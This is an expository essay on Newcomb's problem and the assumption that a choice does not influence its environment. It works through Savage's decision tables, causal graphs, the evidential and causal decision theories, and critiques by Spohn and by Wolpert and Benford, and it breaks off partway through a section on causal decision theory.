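# Newcomb-like problems and the assumption that a choice does not influence its environment

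## Decision tables, causal graphs and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. In its standard Bayesian form, the agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and picks the option that does best on average. This method assumes that the agent's choice does not influence which of those ways the world is. The independence assumption causes no trouble in most decisions. For example, packing an umbrella does not change the weather.

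A Newcomb-like problem is a decision in which something in the agent's surroundings already reflects the choice the agent is about to make. The physicist William Newcomb invented the original case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and, depending on the forecast, either puts money in a box or leaves it empty. The choice and the money are correlated, although neither seems to cause the other. We need both a decision table and a causal graph to state exactly what is odd about this.

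### Acts, states and outcomes

Most of this literature starts from the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which consists of outcomes, states and acts. Outcomes are the good or bad things that can happen to the agent. States, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), are the features of the world that the agent has no control over and is uncertain about. Acts are the options open to the agent, and Savage treats each one formally as a function from states to outcomes.

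A state must therefore be described in enough detail that the act and the state together determine the outcome. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate this with a horse race, where the bet is the act, the winning horse is the state and the payoff is the outcome. They add that the race may already be over. Savage's theory applies unchanged in that case, so long as the bettor does not know who won. A fact that is already settled can thus serve as a state, which matters for Newcomb's problem because the contents of the boxes are settled before the choice is made.

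A decision table has acts as rows and states as columns. In this example, someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The numbers in brackets are utilities, which measure how much she wants each outcome.

| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable stroll (10) | miserable wet stroll (0) |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable stroll (8) | comfortable stroll (8) |

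The walker also has credences, that is, degrees of belief that behave like probabilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, with each state's credence as the weight:

EU(act) = P(state 1) × u(outcome in state 1) + P(state 2) × u(outcome in state 2) + …

If her credence in rain is 0.3, walking without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and walking with it has 8, so she should take it. She should leave it at home if her credence in rain is below 0.2. Savage proved that any agent whose preferences among acts obey his axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, with a single probability function for its beliefs and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

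The formula implicitly assumes that the state is independent of the act, because it uses the same P(state) for every act. The walker can use 0.7 and 0.3 in both rows only because the chance of rain does not depend on whether she takes her umbrella.

Savage's axioms rely on the same assumption. One of them, the sure-thing principle, tells the agent to ignore any states in which two acts have the same outcome. Savage motivated it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and concludes that he should buy it. Pawitan and Lee observe that the story better fits the simpler principle of dominance, which says that if one act does better than another in every state, the agent should choose it. Under either principle, the reasoning is safe only if the purchase does not affect who wins. If buying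 the land made the candidate who is bad for his business more likely to win, he could rightly refuse to buy even though he would buy if he knew who the winner would be, whichever candidate it was.

### The student who sees no point in studying

The classic illustration of how this goes wrong is a student before an exam. "Either I will pass or I will fail," she reasons. "If I am going to pass, studying is wasted effort. If I am going to fail, it is wasted effort too. So I should not study." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with this argument, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts numbers on it:

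| | Will pass | Will not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | pass, no fun (1) | fail, no fun (−8) |
| Do not study | pass, fun (5) | fail, fun (−2) |

Not studying is better in both columns. If the student applies Savage's formula to this table, using the same credence in passing for both acts, not studying scores 4 to 6 units higher than studying, depending on the credence.

The student's reasoning ignores the effect of studying on whether she passes. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, builds the missing condition into the principle of dominance, so that the better row is the right choice only if choosing between the rows makes no difference to the factors that determine the payoff. In the student's case, those factors include whether she passes.

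There are two ways to repair her reasoning. One is to keep the table and let the weights vary from row to row. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

The other repair keeps Savage's formula and replaces the columns with states that her studying leaves alone. She might be a student who will pass regardless, one who will pass only if she studies, or one who will fail regardless. Leaving aside the odd possibility that studying would make her fail, the same beliefs give these three states credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1:

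| | Passes regardless (0.2) | Passes only if she studies (0.7) | Fails regardless (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Do not study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The expected utilities are again 0.1 and −0.6, but dominance has disappeared, because studying is better in the middle column.

Savage's theory requires the second kind of repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Her lifespan is the natural choice for the columns, but smoking shortens it, so the columns must instead describe how her body is disposed to react to smoking. According to the entry, this creates a deeper difficulty, because Savage wanted to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences, yet to build a suitable table the theorist must already know which states the agent believes are independent of its acts.

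### Three senses of independence

So far "independent" has stood for several things at once. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separates them.

*Logical independence* means that every combination of act and state is possible. The student could study and fail, or pass without studying, so her original columns are logically independent of her acts. A column headed "she wastes an evening on studying" would not be, because that state is impossible if she does not study.

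*Probabilistic independence* means that learning which act the agent chooses does not change the probability of the state. In symbols, P(state | act) = P(state), where the bar reads "given". The student's columns do not meet this condition, because her credence in passing is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she does not.

*Causal independence* means that the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. Her columns fail here as well.

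The student's columns fail both of the stronger requirements, so we can't tell from her case which one matters. In other cases, one requirement can be met without the other. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the coin favours heads, so it raises the probability of heads on the next toss, but it has no causal effect on that toss. The two tosses are causally independent but probabilistically dependent. The reverse can happen when a cause works along two routes that exactly cancel. For example, a gene may code for a protein while suppressing another gene that codes for the same protein, so that the first gene's presence makes no difference to the protein's probability.

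### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this and wants only to get as much money as possible.

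| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two calculations, each of them respectable, now give opposite answers. Price works through both.

Start with the repair that kept the student's table and let the weights vary with the row. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability that the box is full is 0.99. Given that it takes both, the probability is 0.01. Treating dollars as utilities, the conditional expected utilities are:

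One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Taking one box has an expected payoff $979,000 higher than taking both. With these prizes, taking one box is still better on average at any accuracy above 50.05%, if the predictor is equally accurate for both choices.

Now apply dominance. The money is already in the opaque box or it is not, and nothing the agent does will move it. If the box is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent gets $1,000 more either way. Savage's formula agrees, provided the weights are the same for both rows. Let q be the agent's credence that the box is full, whatever that credence happens to be:

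One box: q × $1,000,000

Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The value of q drops out of the comparison, so the agent does not even need an opinion about what is in the box.

Like the student's argument, the second argument goes through the columns one at a time and finds the same row better in each. But its columns have at most one of the two faults that the student's had. Whether the box is full is logically independent of the act and, on the ordinary understanding of the story, causally independent of it, but not probabilistically independent. Whether the dominance argument is sound therefore depends on which kind of independence a decision table needs.

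It is tempting to look for better columns, as the student did. They are not hard to find:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

These states are probabilistically independent of the act, since the prediction has a 99% chance of being right whichever act the agent chooses. Neither row dominates, and Savage's formula with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. But the states are not causally independent of the act, because once the prediction has been made, the act determines whether it was right. The earlier table's states are causally independent of the act but not probabilistically independent, so drawing the tables more carefully won't settle which one to use.

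The two main schools of decision theory disagree here. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should rank acts by their expected utility conditional on performing them, which in this case favours taking one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should rank acts by what it can expect them to cause, which favours taking both. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* remarks that each side thinks the other has made the student's mistake.

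Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly and many thought the other half were being silly. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Not everyone who favours taking both boxes relies on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that the causal dominance principle behind the usual argument is false. They instead defend taking both boxes using a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value.

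### Causal graphs

Causal graphs make informal talk of what an act "causes" or "leaves alone" precise enough to calculate with. A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. An effect is direct if no other variable in the diagram lies between it and its cause. A variable with no causes in the diagram is exogenous.

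The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes its standard example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. When atmospheric pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and soon afterwards there is a storm. The graph has two arrows:

barometer ← pressure → storm

Pressure is exogenous here. It is a common cause of the barometer and the storm, so they are correlated even though no arrow joins them.

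Suppose that pressure drops on 20 days in every 100. After a drop, the barometer falls with probability 0.9 and a storm comes with probability 0.9. On other days, each has probability 0.1. On average, the barometer falls on 18 of the 20 low-pressure days and 8 of the 80 others, and storms follow on about 17 of those 26 days. The probability of a storm is therefore about 0.65 if the barometer falls and about 0.12 if it does not.

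That calculation is *conditioning*, which means updating on the information that a variable has a certain value. The update goes backwards along the arrow from the barometer to the pressure, then forwards to the storm.

Suppose instead that someone forces the mercury down by hand. *Intervening* in this way sets the value of a variable and cuts it off from its usual causes, so the arrow from pressure to barometer is removed from the graph. The position of the mercury now carries no information about the pressure, and the probability of a storm is the same as before anyone touched the instrument, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this quantity as P(storm | do(barometer falls)) to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(storm | barometer falls).

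Once the pressure is known, the barometer gives no further information about whether there will be a storm. Among days on which the pressure has dropped, a storm has probability 0.9 whether or not the barometer fell. This is an instance of the *causal Markov condition*, under which a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects. It follows that if two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause in the graph. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had proposed much the same thing in 1956 as his common cause principle.

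Scientists routinely rely on the Markov condition. In a randomised trial, a coin toss determines who gets the drug, which removes every other cause of taking it. If the drug has no effect on recovery, the condition implies that taking the drug and recovering will be uncorrelated, so a correlation is a sign that the drug works.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) lists known exceptions to the condition. It can fail when two variables overlap in meaning, as when one is X + Y and another is Y + Z. It can also fail when the model represents the common cause too coarsely, say as "high" or "low" instead of a number, because the effects then carry extra information about it. And it fails for measurements on certain pairs of entangled particles, whose results are perfectly correlated although neither can influence the other and no local common cause explains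 the correlation. The first two failures come from a poor choice of variables, but the third is a feature of the physical world, so the condition is not a truth of logic.

Causal graphs clarify the dispute over Newcomb's problem. In *Conditioning and Intervening*, Glymour and Meek argue that much of the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theorists comes from the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring that event about. One lesson of their work is that causal decision theory is best understood in terms of interventions, an idea Hitchcock extends in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*.

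The *Causal Models* entry shows how much this can matter, using a graph with the same shape and probabilities as the barometer. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. It tends to make her eat a banana on the way to work and to give her a migraine, but the banana has no effect on the migraine. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. If she conditions on her act, eating the banana comes with a 0.65 chance of migraine and has an expected utility of about −12, against −2.4 for not eating it. If she treats her act as an intervention, the chance of migraine is 0.26 either way, and eating the banana becomes the better option, at −4.2 against −5.2. The two methods agree, though, if Cheryl believes that she really is intervening. She then thinks that the arrow from the deficiency to the banana no longer applies to her, so eating one is no longer evidence that she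 will get a migraine.

The boxes fit the same pattern if the predictor works by scanning the agent's brain the night before, as in the version that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* tells:

act ← brain state → prediction → contents of the opaque box

When the agent conditions on taking one box, the act is evidence about its brain state, and therefore about the prediction and the money. Its credence in the million rises to 0.99. When it treats the act as an intervention, it removes the arrow from brain state to act. Its credence in the million is then the same for both acts, so the expected payoff of taking both boxes is $1,000 higher.

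## Why the independence assumption, the predictor's accuracy and ordinary causation conflict

Neither table for Newcomb's problem has columns independent of the act in every sense. One table uses the contents of the box, which are correlated with the act, and the other uses whether the prediction is right, which depends causally on the act. Replacing "will pass" and "will not pass" with columns that describe how passing would depend on studying solved a similar problem in the student's case. The same method works for any decision with finitely many acts and outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, it gives an exact condition under which taking one box is better, but that condition is hard to meet without supposing that the choice influences the past.

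### States as functions from acts to outcomes

Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, use this method to define causation in terms of Savage's acts, states and outcomes. In one of their examples, a smoker must decide whether to continue or quit, and the only outcomes that matter are getting cancer and not getting it. Four states are then enough:

| State | If she continues | If she quits |
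|---|---|---|
| Gets cancer regardless | cancer | cancer |
| Gets cancer only if she continues | cancer | healthy |
| Gets cancer only if she quits | healthy | cancer |
| Avoids cancer regardless | healthy | healthy |

Each state is a function that assigns one outcome to each act. Smokers' bodies differ in many other ways, such as how susceptible their lung tissue is to tar, but two levels of susceptibility that lead to the same outcome for each act count as the same state. A decision with *a* acts and *c* outcomes therefore needs at most *c* to the power *a* states, which here is 2² = 4.

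The student's repaired table already used states of this kind. Its three columns were three of the four possible functions. The example left out the fourth, an odd one in which she passes only if she does not study.

One drawback is that nobody can observe which state obtains. A smoker who quits will never learn what would have happened if she had continued. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, gives the example of a patient who has surgery at Johns Hopkins and so cannot learn how it would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. The observed outcome rules out some states but leaves several possible. Karni also assigns probability zero to every state that pairs an act with an outcome the agent believes it cannot have.

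### The 0.001 threshold

Newcomb's problem has two acts and four possible payoffs, so there are at most 4² = 16 states. Most of them are impossible. Taking one box can yield only $1,000,000 or nothing, and taking both can yield only $1,001,000 or $1,000. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 states, with credences f, e, q and r:

| State | Credence | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full either way | f | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
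| Empty either way | e | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full only if the agent takes one box | q | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Full only if the agent takes both | r | $0 | $1,001,000 |

(In the earlier dominance calculation, q was the credence that the box is full. From here on it has the narrower meaning in the table.)

Suppose for now that these credences are the same whichever act the agent is considering, as Savage's formula requires. The expected payoffs are:

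One box: (f + q) × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (f + r) × $1,001,000 + (e + q) × $1,000

The four credences add up to 1, so the payoff for both boxes simplifies to (f + r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Subtracting it from the payoff for one box gives:

(q − r) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Taking one box is therefore better if and only if q − r is greater than 0.001. The credences f and e do not appear in this condition because the agent has no reason to leave $1,000 behind if the box's contents would be the same either way.

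To check this against the earlier figures, let f = e = 0.01, q = 0.98 and r = 0. Taking one box then has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. These match the earlier conditional expected payoffs, but Savage's formula produces them using the same weights for both choices.

Other credences also fit a 99% accurate predictor. For the box to be full 99% of the time when the agent takes one box, f + q must be 0.99. For it to be empty 99% of the time when the agent takes both, e + q must be 0.99. So q can be anything from 0.98 to 0.99, as long as r rises with it from 0 to 0.01, and q − r is always 0.98. For a predictor with accuracy p, q − r is 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.001 when p exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as in the conditional calculation.

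So the puzzle does not need an infallible predictor. In *The Definition of States*, Gilboa (2009) finds it hard to see how an agent could know that an omniscient predictor exists and still have a notion of free will, so he changes the story. A predictor that is right 51% of the time avoids this worry, and q − r is still twenty times the threshold.

The threshold depends only on the prizes, since it is the sure $1,000 divided by the possible $1,000,000. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) concludes in general that a suitable choice of utilities will produce a Newcomb-type problem wherever causal probabilities differ from conditional ones. If taking one box raises the conditional probability of the large prize even slightly without causing it, the two calculations will disagree when the sure prize is small enough.

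### What a positive q would mean

An agent with q = 0.98 is almost certain that whether the money is there depends on its choice. Heckerman and Shachter define a decision as a cause of a variable if the decision maker believes that the variable can be different for different choices. By that definition, an agent that gives any credence to q or r regards its choice as a possible cause of what is in the box. The predictor filled the box before the choice, so this looks like backward influence.

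A small probability of q is enough to favor taking one box. Suppose an agent is 99.8% sure that the contents are the same either way and gives the other 0.2% to q. It should take one box, since the expected gain is 0.002 × $1,000,000 = $2,000 and the cost is $1,000. Anyone who recommends taking both boxes on the basis of this table must therefore be very confident that the choice has no influence.

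The two-boxer sets q and r to zero. Heckerman and Shachter do something similar in another example, where a physician recommends for or against a treatment. The patient's possible responses to the two recommendations form sixteen combinations. In four of them, the patient would make the same decision about the treatment whatever the physician said, yet would recover after only one of the recommendations. They give these four probability zero because they assume that the advice can affect recovery only through the treatment. The corresponding assumption in Newcomb's problem is that nothing the agent does now can affect what the predictor did earlier.

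*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) uses possible worlds to explain what a one-boxer means when she says that the box would have been empty if she had taken both. She means that in the closest world where she takes both, the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty. A two-boxer who finds the box empty says that it would have been empty even if she had taken only one. She means that in the closest world where she takes one box, the predictor wrongly expected her to take both. When they imagine acting differently, the one-boxer holds the accuracy of the prediction fixed, while the two-boxer holds the prediction itself fixed.

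David Lewis analysed causal dependence in terms of conditionals like these, but he excluded "backtracking" ones, which reason from a different choice to a different past. On his account, someone can accept the one-boxer's conditional without believing in backward causation. However, q then no longer measures what the act would cause, and the two-boxer can fairly ask why it should affect the decision.

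### Letting the credences vary with the act

The other way to reach $990,000 and $11,000 is to set q and r to zero and drop the assumption that the credences are the same for both acts. The credence in "full either way" is then 0.99 given that the agent takes one box and 0.01 given that it takes both. The act doesn't influence the box in any of the remaining states, but the states are no longer probabilistically independent of the act.

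*States and Eventualities* argues that a state in the axiomatic theory should be understood as an "eventuality", which the theory implicitly assumes to be independent of the process of observing the agent's preferences. The usual way to observe preferences is to offer the agent choices and see what it takes. Newcomb's problem breaks this assumption because the choice that reveals the agent's preference is also evidence about the state.

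The agent can combine the two approaches. Write f₁ and q₁ for its credences given that it takes one box, and f₂ and r₂ for its credences given that it takes both. The box is full after one-boxing in the states with credences f₁ and q₁, and full after two-boxing in those with credences f₂ and r₂. So the difference that the act makes to the probability of the million is:

P(full | one box) − P(full | both) = (f₁ − f₂) + (q₁ − r₂)

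With a 99% accurate predictor, the left side is 0.98. The term f₁ − f₂ is the part from correlation with a box whose contents do not depend on the act, and q₁ − r₂ is the part from contents that do depend on it. The agent can divide the 0.98 between the two terms in any proportion, but they cannot both be zero. But Savage's independence assumption makes f₁ − f₂ zero, and ordinary causation makes q₁ − r₂ zero.

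The predictor's record cannot show how often the box's contents depend on the player's choice. A player who takes one box and finds $1,000,000 learns only that the state is either "full either way" or "full only if the agent takes one box", and thousands of such games would leave the same ambiguity. A randomised experiment, like a drug trial, could resolve it. After the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, each player would toss a coin to determine what they take. The predictor would still be right 99% of the time if the contents depend on the act, but only 50% of the time if it succeeds by reading people's dispositions.

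### Four premises and a proof

The equation leaves open why an agent should want both terms to be zero. Causal graphs help here, because they turn the conflict into a short proof from four premises, each of which has something going for it:

- *Relevance.* The 99% correlation should guide the choice. The credences that the agent uses in deciding therefore give the prediction a different probability for each act.
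- *Exogeneity.* The act has no causes in the agent's model of the decision.
- *The causal Markov condition.* The agent's model satisfies this condition.
- *No influence.* The prediction is not an effect of the act.

Exogeneity, the Markov condition and no influence together contradict relevance. To see why, apply the Markov condition to the act. Given its direct causes, the act is independent of everything that is not one of its effects. By exogeneity, it has no direct causes in the model, so it is independent of all those variables without any qualification. By no influence, the prediction is one of them. Hence:

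P(predicts one box | takes one box) = P(predicts one box | takes both)

But a 99% accurate predictor makes the left side 0.99 and the right side 0.01. If relevance is true, the agent should use those numbers to decide, which is inconsistent with the other three premises. The same proof works for any correlation, however weak.

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, describes a kind of model in which everything causally independent of an act is also probabilistically independent of it. He regards this tenet as characteristic of causal decision theory.

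We can check the result on the graph that the premises allow:

act → payoff ← contents ← prediction

In the causal graph, the act and the prediction are connected only through the payoff, which they both affect. Two such causes of a common effect are independent until someone learns about the effect. An agent that has taken both boxes and counted only $1,000 can infer what the prediction was. While it is still deciding, it doesn't know the payoff, so the act it is considering gives it no information about the prediction.

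### Why the act would have no causes

Exogeneity is probably the most surprising of the four premises, because people's actions have causes, and in the brain-scan version of the story the predictor relies on one of them. But the premise is only about the model the agent uses while deciding. Spohn derives it from a principle he calls "no probabilities for acts".

According to this principle, a model of a decision should not assign probabilities to the acts still open to the agent. The agent forms an intention from its beliefs and desires. It may then come to believe that it will do what it intends, but that belief played no part in forming the intention and so does not belong in the model. Spohn proposed the principle in 1977 and found it more or less explicit throughout decision theory, except in Richard Jeffrey's evidential version. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended it under the slogan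 "deliberation crowds out prediction".

The argument can rest on the strong claim that an agent has no credences about its present options while it is deliberating, or on the weak claim that any such credences are irrelevant to what it should do. The weak claim is enough for Spohn, since he wants the model to contain only what matters for the decision.

If acts have no probabilities, they must be exogenous, meaning that they have no causes in the model. An ordinary causal model has one probability distribution over all its variables, including the act. Without a probability for the act, there is only a family of distributions over the other variables, one for each act. In Newcomb's problem, the family has two distributions, one for taking one box and one for taking both. An arrow from the agent's brain state to its act would require a probability of taking one box given each brain state,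 and neither distribution includes one. The same problem rules out any other arrow into the act.

Spohn points out that Judea Pearl reaches the same position from the opposite starting point. Pearl begins with an outside observer, who can assign probabilities to everything, and then lets the observer become an agent who sets the value of the act. Suppose the observer thinks that the agent is equally likely to have a one-boxing or a two-boxing brain state, that the scanner reads this state perfectly, and that the agent acts in line with it 99% of the time. The observer calculates the probability of a whole course of events by multiplying the probability of the brain state, the probability of the prediction given that state, and the probability of the act given that state. The agent drops the third factor and keeps the other two. The probability of the million is then 0.5 for either act, so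 the expected payoffs are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both.

Assigning no probabilities to acts does not by itself require an agent to take both boxes. An agent without credences about its acts can still think that the box is 99% likely to be full if it takes one box and 1% likely if it takes both. A family of distributions can contain those numbers. The conflict arises because exogeneity rules out a common cause as the explanation of the difference, the no-influence assumption rules out an effect of the act, and the Markov condition does not allow a correlation without one of these explanations.

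Spohn himself came to doubt both principles for two reasons. First, people often predict their own behaviour. Someone may know that she will brush her teeth tonight because she always does. Second, people make plans. Someone who decides to act on whatever she learns tomorrow is making tomorrow's act depend on earlier events, so if she has credences about those events, she also has credences about her act. Both examples concern later acts, so a defender could keep the principles for the choice the agent is making now. But if an agent can settle today what it will do tomorrow, it isn't obvious that choice and action must happen at the same time. This matters in Newcomb's problem because the prediction could be made after the choice but before the action.

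### Which premise to give up

No three of the four premises contradict each other, so it is enough to give up any one of them.

Causal decision theory gives up relevance. Its defenders can agree that the predictor is right 99% of the time, but they do not let the agent use that fact to rank its acts. The agent instead uses its probabilities for hypotheses about how outcomes depend on what it does, which Lewis called dependency hypotheses. The four states in the table above are simple examples.

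Evidential decision theory keeps relevance. The easiest way to do this is to drop exogeneity and assume, as an outside observer would, that a brain state causes both the act and the prediction. This satisfies the Markov condition without the act influencing the prediction. But an evidential theorist need not accept this explanation, because the theory uses only probabilities conditional on acts and so recommends the same act whatever causes the correlation, or if nothing does. The theorist can therefore deny the Markov condition instead. Entangled particles show that exceptions to the condition can be physically real, but those exceptions concern certain quantum measurements, and a brain scan offers no comparable reason to expect one.

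Someone who rejects the assumption that a choice does not influence its environment can draw a causal arrow from the act to the prediction. The correlation between them is then an ordinary causal one, except that the effect comes before the cause. Price defends a view of this kind.

Two further proposals change what the premises are about by locating the choice at a node in the graph that the act depends on. Spohn, reversing his earlier support for taking both boxes, separates the agent's decision from the act. The decision can then occur early enough to cause both the act and the prediction. In functional decision theory, the choice is the output of the agent's decision procedure, and both the act and an accurate prediction depend on that output.

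Some of these options are easy to overlook if the problem is framed as a dilemma in which either the act influences the contents of the box or the states are correlated with the act. Causal decision theorists can accept the second alternative, because they grant the correlation and deny that the agent should act on it. The dilemma also assumes that the rows of the table are acts performed in front of the boxes. Karni emphasises that states get their meaning from the actions used to construct them. If the rows are instead decisions that the agent could have reached before the brain scan, the state "full only if the agent decides on one box" is not strange. An agent with high credence in that state would believe that the decision has a later effect.

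### Is the problem just incomplete?

Some authors think there is no real conflict because the two sides are answering different questions. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the usual description of the problem fits two different games.

The two kinds of player are called Fearful and Realist. In Fearful's game, the predictor controls P(prediction | choice), how the prediction depends on the choice, and the player controls P(choice). If the predictor is perfectly accurate, Fearful's best strategy is to take one box with probability 1 and collect $1,000,000. In Realist's game, the predictor controls P(prediction), and the player controls P(choice | prediction). Realist does not know the prediction, so P(choice | prediction) has to be the same for every prediction. Taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor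 has done.

Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose Realist takes both boxes with probability 3/4, regardless of the prediction. Because the choice and the prediction are then independent, the predictor expects one-boxing at the same rate whether Realist takes one box or both. If it is right 99% of the time when Realist takes one box, it is wrong 99% of the time when Realist takes both. The predictor therefore can't fix its accuracy at 99% for both choices if the player can choose independently of the prediction. A later version, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), calls such a game "over-played", meaning that the players' choices look independent but some combinations of them violate the laws of probability.

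Wolpert and Benford add that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. The proof does work for any accuracy above 50%, but the choice still depends on accuracy, since Fearful should take one box only if the predictor is accurate enough.

A simpler form of the same diagnosis does not mention what each player controls. According to this argument, if the choice is causally independent of the forecast, then P(choice | forecast) = P(choice), which implies P(forecast | choice) = P(forecast). But if the predictor is accurate, P(forecast | choice) differs from P(forecast). The proposed conclusion is that one-boxers and two-boxers must have different probability distributions in mind, that the original story lacks the causal information needed to decide between them, and that only one choice is rational once someone supplies that information.

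But this argument relies on inferring probabilistic independence from causal independence, which is not valid in general. A barometer reading and a storm are strongly correlated even though they are causally independent. For the choice and the forecast, the inference requires the Markov condition and the premise that the choice is exogenous, meaning that it has no causes in the model. The argument therefore proves only that the story is inconsistent with those premises, and an evidential decision theorist can reject exogeneity without changing the story.

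Wolpert and Benford's two ways of breaking down the probabilities do not conflict by themselves either. Any joint distribution can be written both as P(choice) × P(prediction | choice) and as P(prediction) × P(choice | prediction). For the agent in the brain-scan example, the probability that it takes one box and the scanner predicts this is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 either way. The games differ only in which factors the player can set, and it is hard to say what setting a factor means without talking about causes. Wolpert and Benford say that their solution does not need causality, but in a footnote they describe Fearful's choice as causally influencing the prediction.

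The proof also omits the case where the disagreement is most acute, because it covers only players who have some chance of choosing either way. If a player is certain to take one box, the choice is trivially independent of the prediction and the predictor can still be right 99% of the time, so both descriptions fit the actual probabilities. The two sides nevertheless disagree about what this player would have received for taking both boxes, an act with probability zero.

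A more direct reply is that the story fits Realist's game better, because the forecast is made and the contents of the box are fixed before the player chooses. Wolpert and Benford acknowledge that Nozick set up the problem to exclude backward causation. They also note that in ordinary game theory Fearful's game would have two stages, with the player moving first and the predictor responding, and that this contradicts the order of events in the story. This is one of their reasons for using an extended form of game theory. Realist's game fits the stated order without that extension.

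They respond that the order in time is irrelevant, since their analysis stays the same if the algorithm produces its "prediction" after the choice. Spohn agrees that timing is inessential. The two-boxer's argument depends on the act not causing the prediction, and placing the prediction earlier only makes this easier to see. But Spohn's point counts against treating the two games as equally good readings. If the algorithm runs tomorrow on a scan from last night, the choice still has no influence on it. If it runs tomorrow on a video of the choice, the choice does influence it, and both sides will take one box. The two versions have the same order in time but different causal structures, and the original problem resembles the version with the scan.

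A full causal description doesn't end the dispute either. The brain-scan example specifies every arrow and every probability, yet conditioning on the act still favours taking one box, while intervening on it still favours taking both. Both calculations use the same graph and joint distribution, so missing information can't explain why they disagree.

The charge that Nozick's problem is incomplete is right in one respect, because the problem excludes one explanation of the predictor's success without supplying another. The success could be due to a brain state, an earlier decision, or the predictor's ability to work out where the agent's reasoning will lead. Which explanation is correct makes no difference to an agent that only conditions on its act, or to one that only considers what the act will cause. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to locate the choice in something prior to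 the act, because the prediction has to depend on whatever the agent is supposed to be choosing.

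## Causal decision theory: keeping the assumption

Causal decision theory keeps Savage's independence assumption by requiring that states describe only matters the agent cannot influence. The agent gives each state the same credence whichever act it is considering.

Critics of causal decision theory object that people who follow its advice in Newcomb's problem and take both boxes end up poorer than those who take only one. A less familiar difficulty is that the theory must specify what stays fixed when an agent considers acting differently. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature cannot both stay fixed if the agent acts differently.

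### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's version of the theory uses dependency hypotheses as its states. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a dependency hypothesis describes in full detail which of the things the agent cares about depend on what it does now, and how. If K stands for a dependency hypothesis, the utility of an act A is:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K), summed over every K

Here V(A and K) measures how good it would be to do A if K were true. The states describe any ordinary influence the act has, as in the student's repaired table, which had a column for "she passes only if she studies".

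Replacing P(K) with P(K | A) turns this into the evidential formula. The two theories differ only in whether the weights may vary with the act.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist gives positive credence to only two dependency hypotheses. One, with some unknown credence f, is that the opaque box is full whatever the agent does. The other, with credence 1 − f, is that it is empty whatever the agent does. As in the earlier dominance calculation, taking both boxes is $1,000 better for every value of f.

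The agent's estimate of f may well depend on what it expects itself to do. If it has credence p that it will take one box and the predictor is 99% accurate, then f = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p):

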